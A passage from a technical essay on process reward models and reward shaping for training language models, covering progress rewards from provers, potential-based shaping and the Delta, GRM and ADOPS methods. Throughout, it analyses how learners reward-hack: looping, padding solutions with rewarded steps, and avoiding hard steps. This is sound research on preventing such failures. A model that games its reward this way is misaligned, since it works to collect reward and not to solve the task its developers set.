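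A prover can also be weaker than the base policy and still help it. Suppose a strong policy succeeds 90% of the time after a tidy step and 85% of the time after a muddled one, because it can usually recover. A weak prover might succeed 50% of the time after the tidy step and only 10% after the muddled one. The weak prover therefore favors the tidy step by 40 percentage points, compared with 5 for the strong policy. Training the strong policy to copy the weak prover's solutions would probably make it worse, but progress uses only the differences between steps, so the prover's low overall success rate doesn't limit the strong policy.

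### How the choice of prover worked out

Setlur and colleagues first tested prover strength on an artificial task where they could compute progress almost exactly. A small network had to produce ten tokens containing a hidden sequence, such as 3, 6, 0, 3, 5, and earned the outcome reward only for the complete sequence. The prover was a simple program whose strength γ set how strongly it favoured the correct next token. The network had learned from examples produced at strength 5. Progress rewards helped when the prover's strength was between about 8 and 15, and did little outside that range. With a prover of strength 10, the network reached 100% accuracy, higher than the prover's own. All the helpful provers were stronger than the initial network, so the task doesn't show that a weaker prover can help.

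In experiments with real language models, Best-of-4 was the best prover for beam search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, ahead of Best-of-2 and of larger values up to 32. When Gemma models of three sizes served as provers for one another, the 9-billion-parameter prover worked best for the 2-billion base policy, and the 27-billion prover worked best for the 9-billion one. For the 27-billion base policy, the 9-billion prover did better than the 27-billion one.

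In reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues compared two provers, the fine-tuned 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, and the smaller one was better for both base policies. For the 9-billion base policy, the larger prover was an earlier version of the policy in training. That comparison supports using a prover that differs from the policy, but it can't show that a weaker prover beats a stronger one. For the 2-billion base policy, the smaller prover was the near copy, and it did better than a stronger prover that differed more from the policy. The theory predicts little benefit from a near copy, at least at the start of training. Lower noise may explain part of its success. The policy also moved away from its prover as training went on, and Setlur and colleagues report that the base policy outperformed both provers within a few updates.

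They also tried to make the strong prover useful by rewarding it for finishing quickly. They multiplied each success by a discount factor for every step the prover still had to write, so that a useful step would raise the prover's score by shortening the rest of the solution. In training the 2-billion-parameter model, the discounted 9-billion-parameter prover still did worse than the undiscounted 2-billion-parameter one. They attribute this to the strong prover ignoring what the base policy has written and starting its own solution. It then needs about as many steps from a good prefix as from a bad one, so the progress measured under it is again close to zero.

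### Checking the theorem on good provers

Setlur and colleagues back their account of good provers with a theorem about a single update. They assume exact values for $Q^\pi$ and $A^\mu$ and a policy with a separate adjustable number for each step at each prefix. The update is a natural policy gradient, which multiplies each step's probability by an exponential of its credit. With α = 1 and learning rate η,

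$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) = \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\frac{\exp\left(\eta\left[A^{\pi_t}(s,a) + A^{\mu}(s,a)\right]\right)}{Z(s)}$$

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. For a distribution ρ over prefixes and small η, the theorem as published at the ICLR conference in 2025 gives a constant C > 0 such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[V^{\pi_{t+1}} - V^{\pi_t}\right] \;\ge\; C\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_t}(A^{\mu}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\left[A^{\mu}A^{\pi_t}\right]\right]$$

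They call the variance "distinguishability" because it is large when the prover gives the base policy's possible steps very different ratings. They call the other term "alignment" because it is positive when the prover and the base policy tend to agree about which steps are better than average. On this account, a prover that distinguishes steps well improves the base policy unless the two disagree badly.

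The proof in the appendix doesn't establish this. It starts from a standard identity, the performance difference lemma, which gives the improvement as the old policy's progress averaged over the new policy's steps:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[V^{\pi_{t+1}} - V^{\pi_t}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_{t+1}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{t+1}}\left[A^{\pi_t}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $d^{\pi_{t+1}}$ counts how often the new policy visits each prefix when it starts from ρ. Solving the update rule for $A^{\pi_t}$ and substituting it turns the inner average into

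$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t) + \frac{1}{\eta}\log Z(s) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[A^{\mu}]$$

The KL term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one and is never negative, so the proof drops it. Jensen's inequality then shows that the middle term is at least $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[A^\mu]$. Together these steps give

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[V^{\pi_{t+1}} - V^{\pi_t}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_{t+1}}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[A^{\mu}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[A^{\mu}]\right]$$

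The appendix reverses the two averages on the right-hand side. The sign matters because the update usually moves the policy towards steps that the prover rates highly. The new policy's average is then larger, so the correct bound is negative. This makes it useless, since it only guarantees that the policy won't get worse by more than a certain amount.

The appendix correctly expands the expression with the reversed sign into variance plus alignment, but a second slip turns this into variance minus alignment in the next line. The minus sign stays until the end of the proof in both the October 2024 and ICLR versions, even though the ICLR theorem has a plus.

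The improvement is easy to work out directly. For a small learning rate, the exponential is close to a straight line, and the update with a general α changes each step's probability by

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) - \pi_t(a \mid s) \approx \eta\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\left[A^{\pi_t}(s,a) + \alpha\left(A^{\mu}(s,a) - \bar{A}^{\mu}(s)\right)\right]$$

where $\bar{A}^{\mu}(s)$ is the prover's average progress over the base policy's steps at that prefix. Putting this into the performance difference lemma, and using the fact that the base policy's own progress averages to zero, gives

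$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[V^{\pi_{t+1}} - V^{\pi_t}\right] \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_t}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_t}\left[(A^{\pi_t})^2 + \alpha A^{\pi_t}A^{\mu}\right]$$

The squared term is the improvement from outcome reward alone. The prover contributes only through alignment, and its variance does not appear as a separate term.

A small example shows that the problem lies in the theorem as well as in the proof. A solution has two steps. The base policy chooses between two openings with equal probability and then finishes correctly one time in a million after either. The prover finishes correctly 90% of the time after one opening and 10% of the time after the other. Its progress at the start has a variance of 0.16, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.16Cη, measured from the start of the problem. With η = 0.1, that is 0.016C. But one update raises the base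 policy's success rate only from 1 in a million to about 1.2 in a million. The inequality could only hold with C close to zero, and a weaker base policy would require an even smaller C.

The same example undermines a related result in the appendix. According to that result, a prover that differs enough from the base policy will improve it even when the base policy's own advantages, $A^{\pi}$, don't distinguish between its steps. In the first-order formula, those advantages are near zero, so multiplying them by the prover's progress gives almost zero.

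Alignment is the covariance between the two sets of progress values, which equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Distinguishability therefore matters as a multiplier. If the prover and the base policy agree about which steps are better, a prover that separates the steps more sharply speeds up learning. If they disagree, the same sharpness does harm, and a prover that can't distinguish steps at all would be better. The update starts to lower the base policy's success rate once

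$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi}A^{\mu}\right] < -\,\mathbb{E}\left[(A^{\pi})^2\right]$$

The higher α is, the less disagreement it takes to cancel the improvement. Setlur and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model with α = 5. At that value, a negative covariance one-fifth as large as the variance of the base policy's own progress would be enough.

The case for Best-of-K provers still holds, but for a somewhat different reason. They always rank the steps at a prefix in the same order as the base policy, so their alignment is never negative. When success is rare, their Q-values are roughly K times the base policy's. Setlur and colleagues conclude that the improvement grows with K² while alignment may get worse by a factor of up to K. The direct calculation gives an improvement of about 1 + αK times that from outcome reward alone, so it grows linearly with K, and the growth comes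 from greater alignment. At the hard prefix in the table, if the two steps are equally likely and α = 1, the Best-of-4 prover makes the immediate improvement nearly four times as large. At the easy prefix, it increases the improvement by less than 2%.

The formula covers only one small update. Over many updates, a prover might also help by steering the policy towards prefixes from which it later learns to finish. In the two-step example, the base policy would start to choose the opening that the prover favours, which would help if the base policy could also learn to complete that opening more easily. The hidden-sequence task is consistent with this effect, but neither the theorem nor the direct calculation describes it.

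### Training a process advantage verifier

Running the prover from every prefix during training would take a lot of compute, so Setlur and colleagues train a verifier to predict the results. They first sample complete "seed" solutions from the prover. They then label each prefix of a seed solution with the fraction of further rollouts from it that reach the correct answer, as with Math-Shepherd's soft labels.

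A fixed budget can go toward more seed solutions, which cover a wider range of prefixes, or more rollouts per prefix, which make each label less noisy. Setlur and colleagues found that a wider range of prefixes matters more when the budget is small, and less noisy labels matter more when it is large. They used 20 rollouts per prefix and collected more than 300,000 labelled prefixes for each base policy, or about 6 million rollouts.

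They also chose the prefixes selectively. In many failed solutions, the chance of success is good for a while and then drops to zero. The "first pit" is the first step after which no rollout succeeds. The procedure uses part of its budget to find prefixes with a high chance of success, follows failed attempts from there, and uses extra rollouts to locate the pit. It adds every prefix up to the pit to the training data. This worked better than choosing seed solutions at random, especially when there were few seed solutions. The method resembles the search for the first error in human labelling, but the pit marks where the solver stops succeeding, which may not be where the first false statement occurs.

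The verifier is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, fine-tuned to predict the label from the text of the prefix. Many labels lie near 0 or 1, so training samples equally from prefixes whose estimated chance of success is below one half and from the rest. The training data is about ten times as large as for an outcome reward model, because a typical solution has about ten steps and each needs its own label. A Best-of-K prover needs no rollouts of its own, since the formula converts the base policy's Q-values into the prover's.

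To choose α, Setlur and colleagues started at 10 and halved it until results on held-out problems were clearly better than with outcome reward alone, then searched more finely. The best values were 5 for training the 2-billion-parameter model, 3 for training the 9-billion-parameter model, and between 0.2 and 0.5 for beam search. They kept the verifier fixed while the base policy changed. How to choose a good series of provers for an improving policy remains an open problem, and they suggest training the prover and the policy together.

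The model behind a process advantage verifier never predicts progress directly. It predicts the prover's chance of success from a prefix. Adding a step always leads to one particular new prefix, so the value before a step is just the Q-value of the step that came before it:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

The progress reward is therefore the difference between the verifier's scores for two neighbouring prefixes.

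## The case for rewarding only differences of potential

The theory behind rewarding the difference between two neighbouring scores is older than language models. It came out of reinforcement learning experiments in which extra rewards, meant to speed up learning, changed what the learner ended up doing. According to the theory, if the extra reward for a step is only the change in some score from before the step to after it, the best policies stay the best, however bad the score is. People who take this view accept any step reward of that form and distrust all others, whether the reward measures correctness or progress.

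### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and no penalty on the rest.

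Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Every move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If a designer adds 3 for every forward move, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1. Going forward and back again then gives 1, so a learner that repeats this loop enough times collects more reward than it would get for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every backward move fixes this, because the loop then gives −2. With both changes, the four positions can be scored 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the reward added to each move is the change in score.

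A language model can't return to an earlier prefix, because every step makes the text longer. It can still do the equivalent by padding its solution with steps that each earn a positive score.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised the repair. A potential Φ gives every state a number. Potential-based shaping adds to the ordinary reward, for a move from state s to state s′, the amount

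$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, equal to 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The theorem states that every optimal policy under the shaped reward is also optimal under the original reward, and the other way round. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces a similar result back to work by Porteus in 1975.

The proof that this form is sufficient takes one line, which Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, set out. Over an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the shaping rewards add up to

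$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In the sum of shaping rewards, the potential of every state between the first and the last cancels, because it is added when the learner arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Every policy starts in the same state, so if the potential is zero at the end, shaping lowers every policy's expected reward by the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, including among near-optimal ones.

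The problem of summing the multiples of 4 from 1 to 100 shows how potentials cancel. In this example, the potential is the base policy's chance of success, with values invented for illustration. It is zero once the solution ends, and there is no discounting.

| Attempt | Potentials | Shaping rewards | Shaping total | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the sum, adds correctly | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | +0.20, −0.60 | −0.40 | 1 | 0.60 |
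| Rewrites the sum, slips in the addition | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | +0.20, −0.60 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Miscounts, answers wrongly | 0.40, 0.10, 0 | −0.30, −0.10 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Rewrites the sum, makes two idle remarks, adds correctly | 0.40, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0 | +0.20, 0, 0, −0.60 | −0.40 | 1 | 0.60 |

The idle remarks earn no reward, and neither does any other detour. The potentials don't have to be accurate. If the score after the miscount were 5 instead of 0.10, the miscount would earn 4.60 and the next step would lose 5, so the total would still be −0.40.

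### Ending at zero, and discounting

The last step in each row of the table loses whatever potential the solution has built up, even when the answer is right. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why this loss is necessary. Suppose a learner chooses between two goals, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the learner starts from a potential of 0 and there is no discounting, the shaped rewards are 1000 and 110, so it picks the goal with no reward. Setting both final potentials to zero returns the rewards to 0 and 100.

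Withholding the shaping reward on the final step, the rule in Grześ's PhD thesis, does not solve the problem. The shaping rewards then add up to the potential just before the last step minus the potential at the start, so the learner gains by reaching a high-potential state just before it finishes. In text, every finished solution is a separate terminal state, including one cut off by the length limit, so a developer who uses a PRM's score as the potential has to set the potential to zero at the end of every solution, good or bad.

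It is easy to miss the condition that the potential must be zero when a task ends. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's estimate of progress as the potential for a separate learner. They prove that wrong estimates can slow learning but can't change the optimal policy, provided the task never ends and γ is below 1, because the final term then shrinks to zero. But their numerical check uses a three-state task that does end. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report that the best achievable reward changes from 0.90 to 0.71, which is 0.90 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the final potential discounted over two steps, and it should have been zero. The best policy stayed the same in all four of their tests, but a final potential of −10 would have made it better never to finish.

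Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that the discount factor in the shaping reward also has to match the learner's own. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, observes that practitioners sometimes leave it out. If a learner with γ = 0.99 is at a potential of 0.80 and its final step has an even chance of succeeding, taking that step has an expected reward of 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30. If the shaping reward omits the discount, a step that keeps the potential at 0.80 earns 0, so stalling indefinitely is better than trying. If the shaping reward includes it, each such step earns −0.008, and an endless run of them has a discounted total of −0.80, so trying is better. If the learner doesn't discount at all, stalling only delays the subtraction of the 0.80, as long as every solution eventually ends.

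Potentials may change during training. Devlin and Kudenko evaluate each potential at the moment the learner reaches the state:

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

When the learner leaves a state, it then loses exactly the potential it gained on arrival, even if the potential function has changed since. The proof doesn't require the potentials to converge, and Devlin and Kudenko illustrate it with random potentials that never do. A developer can therefore retrain a PRM between rounds without losing the guarantee, as long as the scores within one solution still cancel.

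### What the rule excludes for text

Ng and colleagues also show that an added reward must be a difference of potentials to guarantee that the best policy stays the same, unless the designer knows more about the task. For any other added reward, there is an environment in which it leads to a suboptimal policy. Jenner and colleagues extend this result to a much smaller set of possible environments, in which the designer already knows that certain moves are impossible.

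In a particular environment, added rewards other than differences of potential can also be harmless. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives the simplest case, adding a second copy of the original reward. Doubling the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the added copy need not be a difference of potentials that meets the theorem's conditions.

Because a language model's environment is completely known and each prefix has only one predecessor, requiring step scores to be differences of potential rules out almost nothing by itself. For any set of step scores, if the potential of a prefix is the sum of the scores so far, each step's score is the difference between two potentials. Even the scores that taught Gao and colleagues' model to write steps consisting of an emoji have this form. They break the rule only because the potential doesn't return to zero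 at the end.

For text without discounting, the theorem therefore requires the process rewards of every complete solution to a problem to add up to the same number. If two solutions had different totals, an outcome reward could slightly favour the one with the lower total, and adding the process reward would reverse that preference. When the outcome reward is always 1 or 0 and the policy can solve the problem every time, a weaker condition is enough to keep correct solutions optimal. All correct solutions must have the same process total, and no wrong solution's total may exceed that by 1 or more.

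Ordinary PRMs lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping because their scores add up to different totals for different solutions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is therefore wrong about them when it calls PRMs a direct application of potential-based shaping and credits them with its guarantee. Progress under a prover is explicitly a difference between two values, but whether it meets the remaining conditions depends on how training handles the final step and assigns credit.

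### A protected optimum and an unprotected path

A guarantee about the best policy does not determine how long training takes to find it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that shaping affects Q-learning in the same way as a change to its initial estimates. Q-learning stores an estimated Q-value for every action in every state and corrects the estimates from experience. If one learner receives shaping rewards and another receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s, both make identical corrections given the same experiences. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so learners that choose by comparing actions also behave identically.

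A fixed potential is thus equivalent to an initial guess about how good each state is. Enough experience overrides a bad guess, but this can take a very long time. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a single goal region, a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. The time is only polynomial if the estimates are optimistic and the environment is deterministic. Devlin and Kudenko show that the equivalence fails for potentials that change during training, because an initial guess can't include later changes.

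The ideal potential for a state is the best value achievable from it. With this potential, the best action in each state has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the learner can identify the best action without looking further ahead. Ng and colleagues' approach therefore leads towards using estimates of future success as potentials, which means rewarding something close to progress.

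Most language model training uses policy gradients instead of a table of Q-values, and there the effect of shaping is weaker still. With summed credit, no discounting and a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards from step h onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_h)$. The credit for the step becomes

$$c_h = R - \Phi(s_h)$$

where R is the outcome reward. The subtracted potential doesn't depend on the next step, so it leaves the average update unchanged. A good potential can make the update less noisy, which is valuable. But on a problem where every attempt fails, the average update was zero before shaping and is still exactly zero afterwards.

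Shaping can help more when a learner cuts the sum of rewards short and fills in the rest with a learned estimate of value, because a good potential supplies information that the estimate still lacks. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) report faster learning on simulated robot tasks with potentials trained on a small vision-language model's judgements. Errors in those judgements reduce the speed-up but don't change the task. They cap the potential at 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1, so that the final move still has a positive reward after the potential is subtracted. The theorem doesn't require the cap, but they add it because a learner that receives a negative reward for reaching the goal may take a long time to discover that reaching it is worthwhile.

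### The Delta rule

Gao and colleagues' Delta rule was one of the first attempts to make a PRM safe by taking differences. Let $m_k$ be the PRM's score after step k in a solution with K steps. The rule pays

$$r_k = \begin{cases} m_k - m_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ m_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

Delta resembles potential-based shaping, which would reward a step with its own score minus the previous step's score. Both scores are available as soon as the model has written the step. Delta instead subtracts the next step's score, so the reward depends on a step that the model has yet to write.

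Over a whole solution, the differences cancel and leave only the first step's score. Padding therefore can't raise the total without limit, which was the purpose of the rule. Under summed credit, however, the sum starts at the step in question. Gao and colleagues derive the result themselves: for every step before the last, the credit is

$$c_k = \alpha\,m_k + R$$

where α is the weight on the process reward. Each step's credit includes its own PRM score in full. Potential-based shaping would have subtracted the previous score, which the current step can't affect.

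Under Delta, a high score for step k raises the reward for that step and lowers the reward for step k − 1 by the same amount. The deduction falls on the wrong step to offset the gain, because summed credit for step k counts only rewards from step k onwards. Except at the last step, Delta with summed credit is therefore the same as using the original correctness scores as rewards with single-step credit.

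Adding a PRM score to the reward for a correct answer can change which step training favours. Gao and colleagues give the PRM score a weight of 1 and a correct answer a weight of 5. Suppose one step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 50% of the time, while another scores 0.3 and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time. Their expected rewards are 0.9 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.4 and 0.3 + 5 × 0.6 = 3.3, so training favours the step that leads to a correct answer less often.

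Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that when a shaping potential depends on the action as well as the state, the learner has to correct for it by adding the potential back when it chooses an action. Delta's potential is the negative of the PRM score, so adding it back removes $\alpha m_k$ from the credit and leaves only the outcome reward.

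Training with Delta was nonetheless stable, so limiting the total was evidently enough to prevent the collapse, even without the theorem's guarantee. On MATH, it brought Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to 30.68%, compared with 30.58% for success reward alone, a gain of about five problems in a test set of 5,000. Clipping the scores before taking differences gave 31.44%. When each model always chose its most likely next token, this combination was more accurate than success reward alone on five of six models and less accurate on Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct. The gains were all below one percentage point.

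### An audit of 84,000 solutions

A group at North Carolina State University has tried to obtain the guarantee itself, starting with exploration bonuses, which reward a learner for trying unfamiliar things. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such bonuses into potential-based form. In two small grid worlds, this kept the learner from settling on a suboptimal policy. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) applies two later methods, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) and Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), to PRMs.

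They examined the VersaPRM dataset, which contains about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from many fields. Each line of reasoning is labeled +1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor, and each solution has a right or wrong final answer. For every question, they added each solution's step rewards to its outcome reward and identified the solutions with the highest total. An error is either a wrong solution with the highest total or a correct solution with a lower total. The table gives both kinds of error as a share of all solutions.

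| Reward | Wrong solution at the top | Correct solution below the top | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 3.2% | 44.8% | 52.0% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% | 85.8% |
| GRM and ADOPS (same result) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Correct solutions make up 52.2% of the dataset. With the original labels, about 86% of them had a lower total than some other solution to the same question. Many of them probably scored below longer correct solutions. Preferring those would make answers needlessly longer but not worse. Top-ranked wrong solutions are the greater danger, and Delta had four times as many of them as the original labels.

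That comparison is probably unfair to Delta. Its process total is just the first step's label, so many solutions tie. If every sampled solution to a question is wrong, all those with a good first step can tie for first place, although no better solution was available. The original labels produce more varied totals and fewer ties. Forbes and colleagues don't separate questions with no correct sampled solution from those on which a wrong solution outscored a correct one.

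They also didn't train a model. The audit shows which existing solutions a reward would rank highest, and this is good evidence that summed step labels create an incentive to write the wrong thing. It can't show how a policy would respond to GRM or ADOPS. The two methods also couldn't have failed the audit, because both adjust the totals so that correct solutions score highest.

### Subtracting the average

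GRM in this version is very simple. It subtracts from each step's reward the average of all the step rewards in the same solution:

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}$$

The adjusted rewards always add up to zero, so every complete solution has the same process total and the condition for text holds exactly. If every line in a solution is good, the average is 1 and each step gets an adjusted reward of zero, regardless of the number of steps.

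Suppose the first three steps of a four-step solution are labeled +1, +1 and −1. The average label is 0.5 if the last step is good and 0 if it is poor. The summed credits below exclude the outcome reward.

| Step | Reward, good ending | Summed credit, good ending | Reward, poor ending | Summed credit, poor ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
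| 4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | −1 |

Both versions have a process total of zero, but the fourth step's summed credit is +0.5 with a good label and −1 with a poor one, so the label still affects which fourth step training favours. The first three steps' rewards offset that credit, adding up to −0.5 with the good label and +1 with the poor one, but as in Delta, the fourth step's summed credit does not include them.

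The leak can make the model prefer the worse choice. Suppose the model can attempt a decisive fourth step that succeeds one time in five. Success earns 1.5, which is 0.5 for a good label plus an outcome reward of 1. Failure earns −1 for a poor label and no outcome reward. The expected credit for trying is therefore 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.5, while ending with a true but useless remark earns +0.5 for its good label. Outcome reward alone would favor trying, with an expected 0.2 against 0 for the remark. GRM with summed credit thus teaches the model not to attempt the step, even though the totals that the audit checks are balanced.

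The guarantee does hold if every step receives the total reward of the whole attempt, as in common versions of GRPO. The PRM's contribution is then zero for every solution, and training is identical to training on outcomes alone. GRM therefore cannot both keep its guarantee and use the PRM's labels. Forbes and colleagues mention that their version drops one of the original GRM's "future-agnosticity" conditions, which limited how far a step's correction could depend on later events. They present this as a gain in generality and simplicity, but summed credit can leave out earlier rewards only when those rewards do not depend on later steps.

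*VeriGate* also subtracts an average, but takes it over the summed credits of a whole group of attempts at the same problem. A stylistic habit that raises every token's reward by the same amount throughout the group therefore has no effect on training, which blocks one form of reward hacking. Differences between attempts remain, even those unrelated to correctness, so the method does not preserve the optimum.

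### Keeping correct solutions on top

ADOPS allows process totals to differ and adjusts them only where they would change the best policy. Suppose the highest process reward that an optimal policy earns from a given prefix is 6. ADOPS brings every correct solution to 7, which is 6 plus the outcome reward of 1, so a correct solution with a process total of 4 gains 2. A wrong solution with a process total of 9 loses just over 2, to end slightly below 7, while one with a total of 3 is unchanged. These adjustments enforce the weaker condition when outcome rewards are 1 or 0, and unlike GRM, they leave the PRM some influence over how wrong solutions rank.

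The weaker condition gives a guarantee only for policies that can succeed every time. Suppose the model's decisive step works one time in five, and the process total is 7 for a successful attempt and 3 for a failed one. Trying the step then has an expected reward of 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.8, while a wrong solution full of safe, well-labelled remarks can earn almost 7. The best policy still solves the problem, but a model that can't yet solve it reliably earns more by not trying. Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero avoids this because it also preserves the ranking of imperfect policies. ADOPS also requires the reward an optimal policy would earn, which can only be estimated during training from the correct solutions found so far.

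An earlier attempt to make arbitrary rewards safe ran into a similar conflict. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential from any advice an expert gave, and argued that starting the potential at zero would leave the best policy unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof and showed that bad advice could lead the learner to a suboptimal policy. They derived the missing correction, but once it was applied, good advice no longer sped up learning.

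Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, gives up invariance during training. It biases the learner's choices towards the advice at the start and reduces the bias to zero over time. In their experiments, good advice sped up learning and misleading advice did not prevent the learner from reaching the optimal policy. The equivalent for a language model would be to lower the weight on the process reward until only the outcome reward remains. The PRM could then influence the early updates, when successes are rarest, but by the time its weight reached zero, the model would have to be succeeding often enough to learn from outcomes alone.

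## Whether progress rewards leave the outcome-optimal policy unchanged

Rewarding progress leaves the outcome-optimal policy unchanged if each step's credit also includes the progress of all later steps. This holds for any prover, but the prover then has no effect on the average update. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress, which lets the prover affect the update. If the prover is given a large enough weight, the policy can learn to prefer a step that leads to fewer correct answers.

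### Why summed progress cancels

The progress rewards for a whole solution form a chain of differences in which the intermediate values cancel, as potentials do:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[V^{\mu}(s_{h+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_h)\right] = R - V^{\mu}(s_1)$$

The last value is the outcome reward R, because a finished solution has no steps left for the prover to complete. In the problem about multiples of 4, where the policy was its own prover, the correct solution earned 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60, which is 1 − 0.40. With a prover that had a 0.90 chance of success at the start, the same solution would earn 0.10 and any wrong one would earn −0.90.

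If training adds these rewards to the outcome reward with weight α, a solution earns a total of

$$(1+\alpha)R - \alpha V^{\mu}(s_1)$$

The first term is a positive multiple of the outcome reward, and the second is the same for every policy because every policy starts from the same problem. The combined reward therefore ranks any two policies exactly as the outcome reward does. Preserving the whole ranking is more useful than preserving only the best policy, because a real language model may never reach the best policy, and training involves choosing among imperfect ones.

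Progress rewards are almost the same as the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues. The difference is that a shaping potential must be zero at the end, whereas the prover's value ends at the outcome reward R. This adds one extra copy of R to the total reward, which leaves the outcome-optimal policy unchanged.

In robotics and other settings where the result of an action is uncertain, luck also moves the prover's chance of success, so the rewards for a single attempt no longer cancel exactly. They still cancel on average. This is the performance difference lemma:

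$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

Here τ is an attempt by policy π, and J is a policy's expected outcome reward. The proof uses the same chain of differences. A Q-value is the expected sum of the immediate reward and the next state's value. The intermediate values cancel when averaged over attempts by π, leaving π's expected reward minus the prover's.

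Jia and colleagues use the lemma to show that progress can be the entire reward. A policy's expected total progress is its ordinary expected reward minus a constant, so the policy that makes the most progress also produces the most correct answers.

### When the progress estimates are wrong

A learned reward model predicts progress with some error, and Jia and colleagues prove a limit on the damage in their Theorem 6. Let $\hat r$ be the learned estimate of the prover's progress, and let its mean squared error be at most $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ over some distribution ν of prefixes and steps. Suppose that training finds a policy $\hat\pi$ whose total learned reward is within $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ of the highest possible. Then

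$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$$

The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which any policy could visit a prefix-step pair more often than ν does. The printed theorem leaves $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ outside the square root, but the proof supports only the version above, because $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ bounds the squared error.

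The loss shrinks to zero as the errors do, but for realistic errors the bound is too loose to be informative. With ten steps, a typical error of 0.1 per step and perfect coverage (C = 1), it allows a loss of 2, although the outcome reward only ranges from 0 to 1. Coverage of text is also far from perfect. For any given prefix, some policy writes it every time, so C is at least the number of possible prefix-step pairs divided by the number of steps. Jia and colleagues make a related point about token-by-token training, where the last state contains the whole text, so covering all states is about as hard as covering all complete texts.

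Process advantage verifiers can avoid most of this issue because they compute progress from prefix scores. When the credit is summed, errors in the intermediate scores cancel. If the answer checker supplies the final score, the total is exactly R minus the verifier's score for the problem.

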